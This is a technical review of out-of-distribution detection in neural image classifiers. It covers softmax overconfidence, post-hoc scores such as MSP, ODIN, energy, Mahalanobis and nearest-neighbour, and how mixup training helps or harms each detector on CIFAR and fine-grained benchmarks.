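# Within-class mixup and angular margin losses for out-of-distribution detection in neural classifiers

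## How a classifier's scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that a trained classifier should not try to classify. An image classifier learns from labelled examples of a fixed set of classes, then assigns one of those classes to any image it receives. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will label a chest X-ray as one of the ten. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or another system can deal with them. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data and belongs to one of the same classes; otherwise it is OOD. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) coined the task's name in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution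 Examples in Neural Networks*. Their simple method is still the baseline for most later work.

### Why an unfamiliar input gets a confident label

The network computes one raw score per class, the logit $f_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so none is left for "none of these". An unfamiliar image seldom gets an even spread, such as 10% for each of ten classes, because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. A class whose logit is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times the probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class had a mean probability of 91%.

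Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the problem is built into ReLU networks, a very common type. ReLU units pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input $x$ is scaled up to $\alpha x$, it stays in a single region once $\alpha$ is large enough. From there the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so the top probability tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same linear part in a region and that the input space is unbounded. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images.

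Hein and colleagues tested how much protection the bound on pixel values gives. They scaled up noise images until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median scaling factor of 8.1. When they projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the network still gave 99.9% of them more than 95% confidence. Real photographs produced less extreme results. The standard CIFAR-10 network had a mean top probability of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.764 on objects from a hundred other classes. The last two figures are high for images that belong to none of the ten classes, but they are lower than 0.949, and a detector can use only differences of this kind.

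### Length and direction

The last layer computes the logits from the feature vector $z$, which is the output of the last hidden layer. For class $k$ it takes the inner product of $z$ with a learned weight vector $w_k$ and adds a bias $b_k$. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate the norms from the angle:

$$f_k = w_k^\top z + b_k = \|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_k + b_k$$

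Here $\theta_k$ is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class $k$. After training, $\|w_k\|$ and $b_k$ are constants. A new input can act on the logits only through the feature norm $\|z\|$ and the angles. The lead of class $j$ over class $k$ is

$$f_j - f_k = \|z\|\left(\|w_j\|\cos\theta_j - \|w_k\|\cos\theta_k\right) + b_j - b_k$$

so the feature norm multiplies whatever difference the angles make.

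The softmax output alone does not distinguish a feature vector closely aligned with a class's weight vector from a longer one that is only loosely aligned. In a two-class classifier with weight norms of 1 and no biases, a feature vector of length 5 with cosines of 0.6 and 0.4 to the weight vectors gives logits of 3 and 2 and a top probability of 0.73. Increasing its length to 25 without changing its direction raises the logits to 15 and 10 and the top probability to 0.993. Rotating the original vector until it aligns with the first weight vector, at right angles to the second, gives logits of 5 and 0 and the same top probability of 0.993.

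As Hein and colleagues scale up an input, the direction of its feature vector eventually settles while its length keeps growing, and this growing length makes the classifier confident. Nguyen and colleagues observed that natural OOD images can also have long feature vectors, which raise their logits without justification.

The feature vector $z$ may have a component orthogonal to all the weight vectors. This component lengthens $z$ and shrinks every cosine in exact proportion, so the logits do not change. *ViM* (2022) uses it for detection, on the grounds that it differs between ID and OOD inputs even though it does not affect classification. The term "norm" is also ambiguous in this literature. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) distinguishes the length of the feature vector from the length of the logit vector, and distance to the origin from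 distance to a decision boundary. Below, length means the length of $z$ unless the text specifies the logits.

### Accept or reject

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts the input as ID if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and rejects it as OOD otherwise. Practitioners usually set $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires no knowledge of the OOD inputs. For image classification, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines an image as OOD if its true class is not one of the classifier's classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is therefore still ID for a classifier that has a dog class.

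Nearly every paper uses two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted, for all values of the threshold $\lambda$. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

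Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all three OOD inputs, and the one at 0.6 scores higher than two of them. Eight of the nine ID–OOD pairs are therefore in the right order, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. With only three ID inputs, no threshold keeps exactly 95% of them, so this example uses $\lambda = 0.6$, which keeps all three. The OOD input at 0.7 also passes this threshold, so the false positive rate is 1/3.

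If the weakest ID score falls from 0.6 to 0.35, AUROC drops to 7/9, and the false positive rate doubles to 2/3 because the threshold has to be low enough to keep that input. FPR95 is more sensitive than AUROC to the low tail of the ID scores, so a classifier can have a respectable AUROC and a poor FPR95. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 85.0% against images of house numbers, but at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs, it accepted 78.3% of those images as ID.

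FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both treat the same class as positive. Most of the papers on individual scores treat ID inputs as the positive class, as above, but Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. This choice does not affect AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, but it changes what FPR95 measures. With OOD inputs as positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags as OOD when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

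### The image sets, near and far

Most experiments train on one public image set and use others as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes, with 500 training images each. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers taken from the street. LSUN contains images of scenes, with 10,000 test images in ten categories. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes.

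The same out-of-distribution dataset can be easier or harder to detect depending on how its images are prepared. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) fitted TinyImageNet and LSUN images to the CIFAR format either by cropping a 32-pixel patch or by shrinking the whole image. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and their detector, FPR95 was 17.3% on the cropped TinyImageNet images and 44.3% on the shrunken ones. A shrunken image resembles a CIFAR image more closely because it keeps its global layout. Overlap between the datasets also causes errors, and Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images whose content also occurs in CIFAR.

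Researchers sort these test sets into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD, which are clearly different. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD images show new classes in a familiar style, and far-OOD images also change the style or domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are near and SVHN is far. Near-OOD images can be much harder to detect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used the same detector on one CIFAR-10 network and got an FPR95 of 2.42% against SVHN and 38.83% against CIFAR-100.

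The boundary between near and far inputs varies from study to study. Because ImageNet's classes are so varied, Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how difficult they were for detectors rather than by meaning, so the "near" sets are harder by definition. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured distances in the feature space of CLIP, a large image-and-text model. By that measure, SVHN and LSUN both fall into a middle group for CIFAR classifiers, but for a TinyImageNet classifier, LSUN is near and SVHN is far.

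### Five scores

Three of the five scores that recur in this literature start from the logits. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of Hendrycks and Gimpel is the simplest:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

A classifier's top probability can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs well even when the classifier is overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave unfamiliar scenes a mean top probability of 72%, but most CIFAR-10 images scored higher, so the AUROC was 95%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, which is easier to get right than the probabilities themselves.

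ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, adds two adjustments. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it nudges every pixel of the input by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\tilde x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\tilde x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde x = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\right)$$

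Here $S_{\hat y}(x;T)$ is the softmax probability of the predicted class at temperature $T$. A very high temperature such as 1,000 makes the exponential nearly linear, so the score ranks inputs almost exactly by how far the top logit is above the average logit. The nudge tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between them. With a DenseNet (a standard convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 on TinyImageNet patches from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, the authors chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD set, which a detector in use would not have.

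The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, has no need of tuning if $T$ stays at 1:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = T\log\sum_k e^{f_k/T}$$

Negative energy behaves like a smooth version of the largest logit. At $T=1$, energy is related to MSP by $\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k f_k$. A familiar input has a high largest logit and low energy, which partly cancel in the sum, so MSP loses information about the overall height of the logits. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image with similar softmax confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, but clearly different negative energies, 11.19 and 7.11. Averaged over six OOD sets, the energy score cut FPR95 from MSP's 51.04% to 33.01% but raised AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and AUROC fell on SVHN and on a set of textures.

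The other two scores use the geometry of the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and score an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c\; -(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

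The inverse covariance in the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where training features hardly vary. The distance assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, but the features that Sun and colleagues examined failed a normality test. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the score without classes does about as well, which suggests that the score does not rely on the classifier's confidence. Much of the performance in the best published results comes from additions to the distance. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on SVHN, Lee and colleagues got an FPR95 of 45.5% with the distance alone, compared with 67.5% for MSP and 13.5% for ODIN. Adding an ODIN-style input perturbation and a weighted sum over several layers lowered it to 3.6%.

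The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues drops the Gaussian clouds. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\left\|\frac{z}{\|z\|} - \bar z_{(k)}\right\|$$

where $\bar z_{(k)}$ is that neighbour, with $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100. For unit vectors the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so this is a score of direction alone.

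Sun and colleagues ran all five on the same kind of network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the standard loss, and averaged over five OOD sets:

| Score | Computed from | Role of feature length | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | logits | multiplies logit gaps | 57.67% | 90.86% |
| ODIN | logits, after a nudge to the input | multiplies logit gaps | 38.43% | 93.04% |
| Energy | logits | scales the logits | 38.02% | 93.05% |
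| Mahalanobis | features | part of the distance | 37.94% | 86.50% |
| Nearest neighbour | features, scaled to length 1 | none | 29.15% | 94.55% |

The ranking of the five scores changes with the test set, which the averages don't show. The Mahalanobis score had the lowest FPR95 of the five on SVHN, at 9.24%, and the highest on Places365, a set of scenes, at 83.50%.

To test how much of the detection signal lies in direction, Nguyen and colleagues took trained networks, scaled the features and weight vectors to length 1 and deleted the biases, leaving only the cosines. AUROC changed by −0.2 to +2.4 points in three of four combinations of network and dataset, but fell from 80.28% to 75.01% in the fourth, a DenseNet on CIFAR-100. They conclude that the angle retains most of the performance, which fits the first three cases but overstates the result for the fourth. Because the test removes weight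 norms and biases as well as feature length, it cannot isolate the effect of length. Replacing the weight vector $w_k$ with the class mean $\mu_k$ raised the same DenseNet's AUROC to 89.11%, so the direction of a class's features seems to be a better reference than the direction of its weights. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) points out that angles do not change when the whole feature space is rescaled, so they allow comparison between models whose features differ in scale.

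### Three families of methods

All five scores are post-hoc detectors, which means they work on a trained network without changing its weights. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, argue that such detectors need few resources to deploy and cannot harm the classifier's accuracy. However, the features and logits that ordinary training happens to produce limit what these detectors can extract.

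Another family trains the network on example outliers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier with a penalty on ID images whose energy is above one margin and on outlier images whose energy is below another:

$$L = \max(0,\,E(x_{\text{in}})-m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x_{\text{out}}))^2$$

The researchers took the outliers from a huge collection of web images after removing everything that also appears in CIFAR. Average FPR95 for CIFAR-10 fell from 33.01% to 3.32%. No post-hoc score in the same comparison comes near that, but the method depends on having training outliers that resemble those the classifier will meet later. Hein and colleagues used noise images as outliers, each altered to maximize the network's confidence. AUROC for their CIFAR-10 network rose from 85.0% to 98.1% on SVHN but fell from 85.6% to 85.2% on CIFAR-100. Training on noise evidently doesn't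 help a network detect unfamiliar objects. If the training outliers come from the same classes as the test outliers, the task becomes ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that the two sets share no classes, a rule that the first version of their benchmark broke.

The remaining family of methods uses only ID data and changes the training to reshape the features. Some of these methods alter the examples, such as mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images. Others alter the loss, for instance by adding a margin to the angle between a feature vector and its class direction.

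Much of this work rests on the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect when each class occupies a smaller part of the feature space. For example, if ten classes are evenly spaced around a circle of feature directions and each spreads over 30 degrees, they fill 300 of the 360 degrees, and an unfamiliar input will usually land among the members of some class. If each class spreads over only 10 degrees, 260 degrees are free, and any score that measures direction can be used to recognise an input that lands there as unfamiliar. The same reasoning applies to real feature spaces, which have hundreds of dimensions and far more room. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument in *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where they suggest that training on points near the examples should draw the decision boundary closer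 around the in-distribution (ID) data.

Sun and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls feature vectors of the same class together. Plots of its features showed tighter and more distinct classes, and average FPR95 with the nearest-neighbour score fell from 29.15% to 11.07%. They attribute this result mainly to a compact, normalised feature space. However, some of the gain may come from a better-trained network in general, because the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs and the standard one for 100, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also higher (95.07% against 94.21%).

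Measurements on ID data also cannot fully test the hypothesis, because the loss that tightens the known classes is never computed on OOD inputs. The network may map an unfamiliar image into the space freed between classes, or into one of the tightened classes, where it will look more typical than before. Compression can also cause problems of its own. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* identifies two types of feature collapse in networks trained with an earlier loss that normalises the logits. Finally, the freed space helps only if the score is sensitive to it. The nearest-neighbour distance depends directly on the gaps between classes, but the energy score depends on how large the logits are, and a long feature vector can keep them large even in a direction where no class lies.

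## Mixup across classes and its uneven effect on detectors

Mixup changes the training examples but not the network or its loss function. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *mixup* to make classifiers more accurate. It also makes them less confident, which can greatly help or hurt a detector.

### Training on blends

Mixup draws two training examples at random, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, and averages the images and the labels with the same weight:

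$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

Each label $y$ is a vector with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. With $\lambda = 0.7$, mixup blends a picture of a bird with a picture of a truck by weighting each pixel 70% bird and 30% truck, and gives the result a label of 0.7 for bird and 0.3 for truck.

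The Beta distribution produces weights between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls how they are spread. At $\alpha = 1$ every weight is equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ pushes the weights towards 0 and 1, so most blends are close to one of the originals, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 mixup approaches standard training. On ImageNet, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues improved accuracy with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values made the network underfit. On the CIFAR sets they used $\alpha = 1$, and mixup cut the test error of a ResNet-18 from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. With ten classes of equal size, about nine in ten random pairs come from different classes. Mixing only same-class pairs did not bring these accuracy gains.

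The theory behind mixup is vicinal risk minimization. Standard training minimizes the average loss at the $n$ training examples:

$$R_\delta(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

A large network can bring this average close to zero by memorising the examples, and nothing in the formula constrains its behaviour anywhere else. Vicinal risk minimization replaces example $i$ with a distribution $\nu_i$ of points around it, its vicinity, and minimizes the loss averaged over all of these distributions:

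$$R_\nu(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\sim\nu_i}\bigl[\ell(f(\tilde x),\tilde y)\bigr]$$

Chapelle and colleagues, who formulated the principle in 2000, used a Gaussian vicinity, which amounts to adding random noise to each input and keeping its label. Flipping or slightly rotating an image follows the same principle. In mixup, the vicinity of an image consists of the straight lines from it to all the other training images, and the label changes along the way. "Near the data" describes these points only loosely, since an equal blend of a bird and a truck looks like neither. The earlier argument that training on nearby points draws the decision boundary closer around the ID data is also weaker here, because blends across classes fall in the gaps between classes, which are best kept empty for detection.

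### The logits that fit a mixed label

In a two-class problem only the difference between the two logits matters. If $d = f_1 - f_2$, the softmax gives class 1 the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. For a blend with the label 0.7 and 0.3, the cross-entropy loss and its derivative are

$$L(d) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = p - 0.7$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where $d = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If a network gives this blend $d = 5$, the loss is 1.51, above the minimum of 0.61, so training lowers $d$. For an unmixed image, the derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is $p - 1$, which is negative at every finite $d$, so standard training always pushes $d$ higher.

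For a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the best difference between the two classes' logits is $\ln(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$. This exceeds 4.6 only when $\lambda$ is above 0.99, and at $\alpha = 1$ only 2% of blends are that close to one of the two original inputs. The network therefore learns intermediate confidence between the classes and rarely has to produce a large logit difference.

This softening also partly affects ordinary images. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proves that the mixup loss equals a standard training loss on altered examples, with random zero-mean noise added to each image and label. The size of the alteration depends on the mixing weights. At $\alpha = 1$, the more heavily weighted image in a blend has an average weight of 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 goes to a random training image. With ten equally sized classes, the dominant image's label is then on average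 0.775 for its own class and 0.025 for each of the others. To match this average label, the logit for the image's own class must exceed each of the others by $\ln(0.775/0.025)$, or about 3.4.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which mixup cannot reach the same solution as standard training. The input is either −1 or 1, and the label is positive with probability 1/4 at −1 and 3/4 at 1. A logistic model with logit $b + wx$ matches these probabilities exactly when $b = 0$ and $w = \ln 3$. Mixing opposite inputs produces points $u$ between −1 and 1, where the average label is linear in $u$, equal to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{u}{4}$. The model's curve is steeper in the middle, so at $u = 0.5$ it predicts 0.634, while the average label is 0.625. Mixup training therefore gives a smaller $w$, which lowers the prediction at the original input $x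 = 1$ below 3/4.

A flexible enough model can train with mixup without losing confidence on ID images. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) derives the best possible classifier under mixup and shows that, under mild conditions on the data, it also minimizes the standard loss on the original examples. Real networks tend to be less confident on ID images after mixup because their outputs change smoothly from one input to the next.

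### Why it might help, and why it might not

If OOD inputs often resemble a mix of classes, a network trained on blends should give them middling confidence. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) gave early evidence for this in *On Mixup Training*. They found that mixup networks were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, and were less prone to overconfidence on OOD images and random noise. When they trained networks on blended images with the unmixed label of the nearer class, the calibration benefit disappeared. Much of the effect evidently comes from the soft labels, which stop the largest logit from growing far beyond the others.

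However, a detector needs ID and OOD inputs to score differently, and lower confidence on OOD inputs alone doesn't guarantee that. If mixup lowers the typical top probability from 0.99 to 0.85 on ID images and from 0.95 to 0.70 on OOD images, detection gets easier. If the OOD probability falls only to 0.86, OOD images typically score higher than ID images. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that a large $\alpha$ made networks underconfident on ID data. They link this to blends that coincide with a real image but have a different label, which gives the network conflicting labels for the same point.

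Scores computed from the logits are the most vulnerable to this problem, because they rely on ID inputs having larger logits, or larger gaps between logits, than OOD inputs. A score that measures only the direction of the feature vector does not necessarily get worse when the logits shrink.

### Eleven detection methods on CIFAR-10

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, measured the effect for eleven detection methods. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup and tested them on six OOD sets: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SVHN, textures, Places365 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Seven of the methods show the pattern, with the averages as published:

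| Score | Computed from | AUROC without mixup | AUROC with mixup | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | logits | 88.05% | 84.44% | −3.61 |
| ODIN | logits, after a nudge to the input | 87.30% | 66.35% | −20.95 |
| Energy | logits | 88.74% | 73.40% | −15.34 |
| Mahalanobis | features | 89.55% | 91.31% | +1.76 |
| Nearest neighbour | features, direction only | 91.26% | 93.80% | +2.54 |
| ViM | features and logits | 88.41% | 88.67% | +0.26 |
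| Hyperspherical confidence | length and direction of the output | 85.04% | 90.30% | +5.26 |

AUROC fell most on SVHN, from 85.38% to 55.39% for the energy score and from 82.37% to 39.11% for ODIN. An AUROC below 50% means that ODIN usually scored house numbers as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 images. MSP's AUROC dropped only modestly, but its FPR95 rose from 37.21% to 78.12%, which made it nearly useless at that strict threshold. Choi and colleagues follow the OpenOOD protocol, so FPR95 here is the share of ID images flagged as OOD. It would be expected to rise if mixup had lowered the confidence of many ID images into the range of the OOD ones.

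Energy may lose more than MSP partly because cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy score but not the loss or MSP. In standard training, the gap between the top logit and the others keeps growing, which tends to push up the top logit of ID images and make their energy distinctive. Mixed labels limit the gap and so remove much of this upward push. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a shift common to all logits doesn't change ODIN's score either, and ODIN lost more than energy did.

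Some feature-based scores also got worse with mixup. NCI, a recent one, fell from 90.49% to 82.04%, and fDBD, which uses distances to the decision boundaries, fell from 76.30% to 20.49%. An average that far below chance means that fDBD still separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order, and reversing its sign would give almost 80%. It was already erratic without mixup, at 94.44% on MNIST and 57.27% on textures, so an implementation fault is as likely to explain the drop as mixup itself. The two scores that clearly gained, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbour, both compare a new feature vector with the training features.

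Some of the published averages need correcting. The six nearest-neighbour results average 92.81% with mixup, not 93.80%, and 91.08% without it, so the gain is about 1.7 points, not 2.54. The score still improved on all six sets. Choi and colleagues state in the text that their own method gained 6.38 points, but their tables give 5.26. They also state that its FPR95 fell by 37.67 points, but the averages in the table show a fall from 69.40% to 36.47%, or 32.93 points. The same table's column of changes gives 27.29, which matches a different mixup result elsewhere in the paper.

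### Why the hyperspherical score gains

The network of Choi and colleagues has two outputs, a length $\hat R$ and a direction vector $\hat d$, and their product should equal the label vector. A correct direction vector has length 1, so the amount by which the output misses that length serves as the measure of uncertainty:

$$u(x) = \hat R(x)\,\bigl|\,\|\hat d(x)\| - 1\,\bigr|$$

An input with a large $u$ counts as OOD. When all training labels are pure, the network pushes its outputs towards single class directions, where $u$ is close to zero, even for OOD inputs. Mixed labels are shorter vectors, because the straight line between two points on a sphere runs inside the sphere. The label vector $(0.7, 0.3)$, for example, has length $\sqrt{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 0.76$. A network that has learned such labels can output an equally short direction vector for an ambiguous input, which raises $u$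 to 0.24 when $\hat R = 1$.

This explanation holds only if the network fits $\hat d$ to the mixed label without rescaling it. If training first rescaled the label to length 1, as the general form of the method suggests, the signal would vanish. A small experiment with two classes in the plane supports the basic idea even without mixup. The points with $u$ above 0.15 lay near the decision boundary, and their direction vectors lay along the line between the two class directions.

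Choi and colleagues call this large gain a structural advantage of their method, but their score was weak to begin with. Without mixup it had the second-lowest AUROC of the eleven, and with mixup it is still about 2.5 points below the nearest-neighbour score.

### Mixing while the features form

A classifier's logits need not inherit the softness of mixed labels if the mixing stops before the classifier learns its weights. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, train in two stages. In the first stage they train only the part of the network that produces features. They give each class $k$ a learned unit vector $\mu_k$, project each image's features to another unit vector $z$, and minimize

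$$L = -\sum_k S_k \log \frac{\exp(z^\top\mu_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z^\top\mu_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature and $S_k$ is the share of the label that belongs to class $k$. An extra term keeps the class vectors at right angles to each other. Half of each batch consists of ordinary images and half of blends with $\alpha = 1$. For a blend labelled 0.7 and 0.3, the best $z$ has cosines to the two class vectors that differ by only $0.85\tau$, so the blend ends up between the classes. Bahavan and colleagues regard blends as stand-ins for unknown classes that resemble known ones, and want the network to learn to keep such images away from the class centres.

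The second stage freezes the features, discards the projection and class vectors, and trains a new classifier with standard cross-entropy. The detection score is this classifier's largest logit.

They also apply label smoothing in the first stage, which takes a small fixed amount of the label away from the true class and spreads it over the others. To separate the two effects they define two measures. Angular separability is the cosine between an unknown image's feature vector and its closest match among the known test images, averaged over all unknown images, so a lower value is better. Norm separability is the AUROC of the feature norm when used alone as a detection score. Their tests cover three sets of fine distinctions, namely bird species, car models and aircraft types, and divide the unknown classes into easy and hard ones. Averaged over the three sets, the results are:

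| First-stage training | Accuracy | AUROC, easy / hard | Angular separability (lower is better) | Norm separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89.56% | 86.94% / 79.42% | 0.738 | 75.5% |
| Label smoothing | 89.00% | 90.22% / 79.10% | 0.778 | 83.0% |
| Mixup | 91.66% | 91.32% / 80.85% | 0.666 | 64.6% |
| Both | 92.60% | 93.00% / 83.20% | 0.720 | 84.7% |

Mixup alone moved unknown images further in angle from their nearest known neighbours on all three datasets, but it made feature length less informative. On the aircraft dataset, the separability of known and unknown images by feature norm fell from 71.06% to 55.80%, barely better than chance. Label smoothing moved unknown images closer in angle and made feature length more informative. Combining the two methods gave the best detection.

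The angular measure covers only unknown images, which is a weakness. If mixup spread all the features further apart, known images would also move away from their neighbours, and a detector would gain less than the measure suggests. AUROC does not depend on that measure, and it improves with mixup both with and without label smoothing.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Direction-based scores can also get worse, at least when the features are already good before training. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested DINOv2, a large vision model that learned its features from unlabelled images. With the nearest-neighbour score and ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID data, the model had an average FPR95 of 29.27% over four OOD sets before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the average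 slightly, to 28.34%, but only the result on the textures set improved, while results on the other three got worse.

Zhao and colleagues observed that plain mixup makes feature norms grow during fine-tuning and harms detection. They also argue that it blurs the boundary around classes that the model already separates well. Their remedy adapts the strength of mixing to each class. If $s$ is the validation accuracy for the class of image $x_i$ and $w$ is a scaling factor, they draw

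$$\lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\sigma,\sigma), \qquad \sigma = 1 - ws, \qquad \hat\lambda = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$$

and give $x_i$ the weight $\hat\lambda$, with the rest going to an image of a different class. The last step ensures that $x_i$ always dominates the blend. With $w = 1$, a class at 90% accuracy has $\sigma = 0.1$, and its images keep an average weight of 0.94. A class at 50% has $\sigma = 0.5$ and an average weight of 0.82. Easy classes therefore stay almost unmixed, while difficult ones get stronger blends. A separate penalty, either on the squared feature norm or in the form of label smoothing, holds the norms down.

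With both parts, FPR95 fell to 23.85%. It was 24.96% without the adaptive weight and 30.43% without the penalty, which is worse than with no fine-tuning. The penalty's much larger effect is puzzling if feature length is the problem, because the usual nearest-neighbour score does not depend on length. Growing norms may do harm indirectly, because training that can reduce the loss by lengthening features does less to improve their directions. A penalty on length would remove that shortcut.

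### The score and the stage of training

Bahavan and colleagues also report a result that does not fit the CIFAR-10 pattern. They added mixup to a conventional classifier that learned its features and final layer together, and used the largest logit as the detection score. AUROC rose in all twelve comparisons, although the energy and ODIN results suggested that detection would get worse. The comparisons covered three image sets, easy and hard unknowns, and networks with and without pretraining. For car models without pretraining, AUROC rose from 79.31% to 87.38% on the easy unknowns. The nearest-neighbour score did worse than the largest logit on the mixup networks in ten of the twelve cases.

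Label smoothing and a large gain in accuracy may explain why that experiment differed. Both versions of the classifier used label smoothing, which in the two-stage ablation more than offset the damage mixup did to feature length. Mixup also raised the classifier's accuracy on cars from 76.5% to 86.9%, and a network that better distinguishes known car models is likely to detect unknown ones more often. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is already high, so mixup has much less room to improve detection in this way.

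Whether mixup helps or hurts a detector thus depends mainly on what the score measures and which part of the network is trained on mixed labels. Logit scores are most at risk when the final layer is trained on them, unless a large gain in accuracy or a second form of regularization compensates. The largest logit can become a better score when mixup is used only to train the features and the final layer is then trained on ordinary images. Scores that compare a new input with the training features improved with mixup when the network was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but when DINOv2 was fine-tuned, mixup helped the nearest-neighbour score only in combination with a penalty on feature growth.

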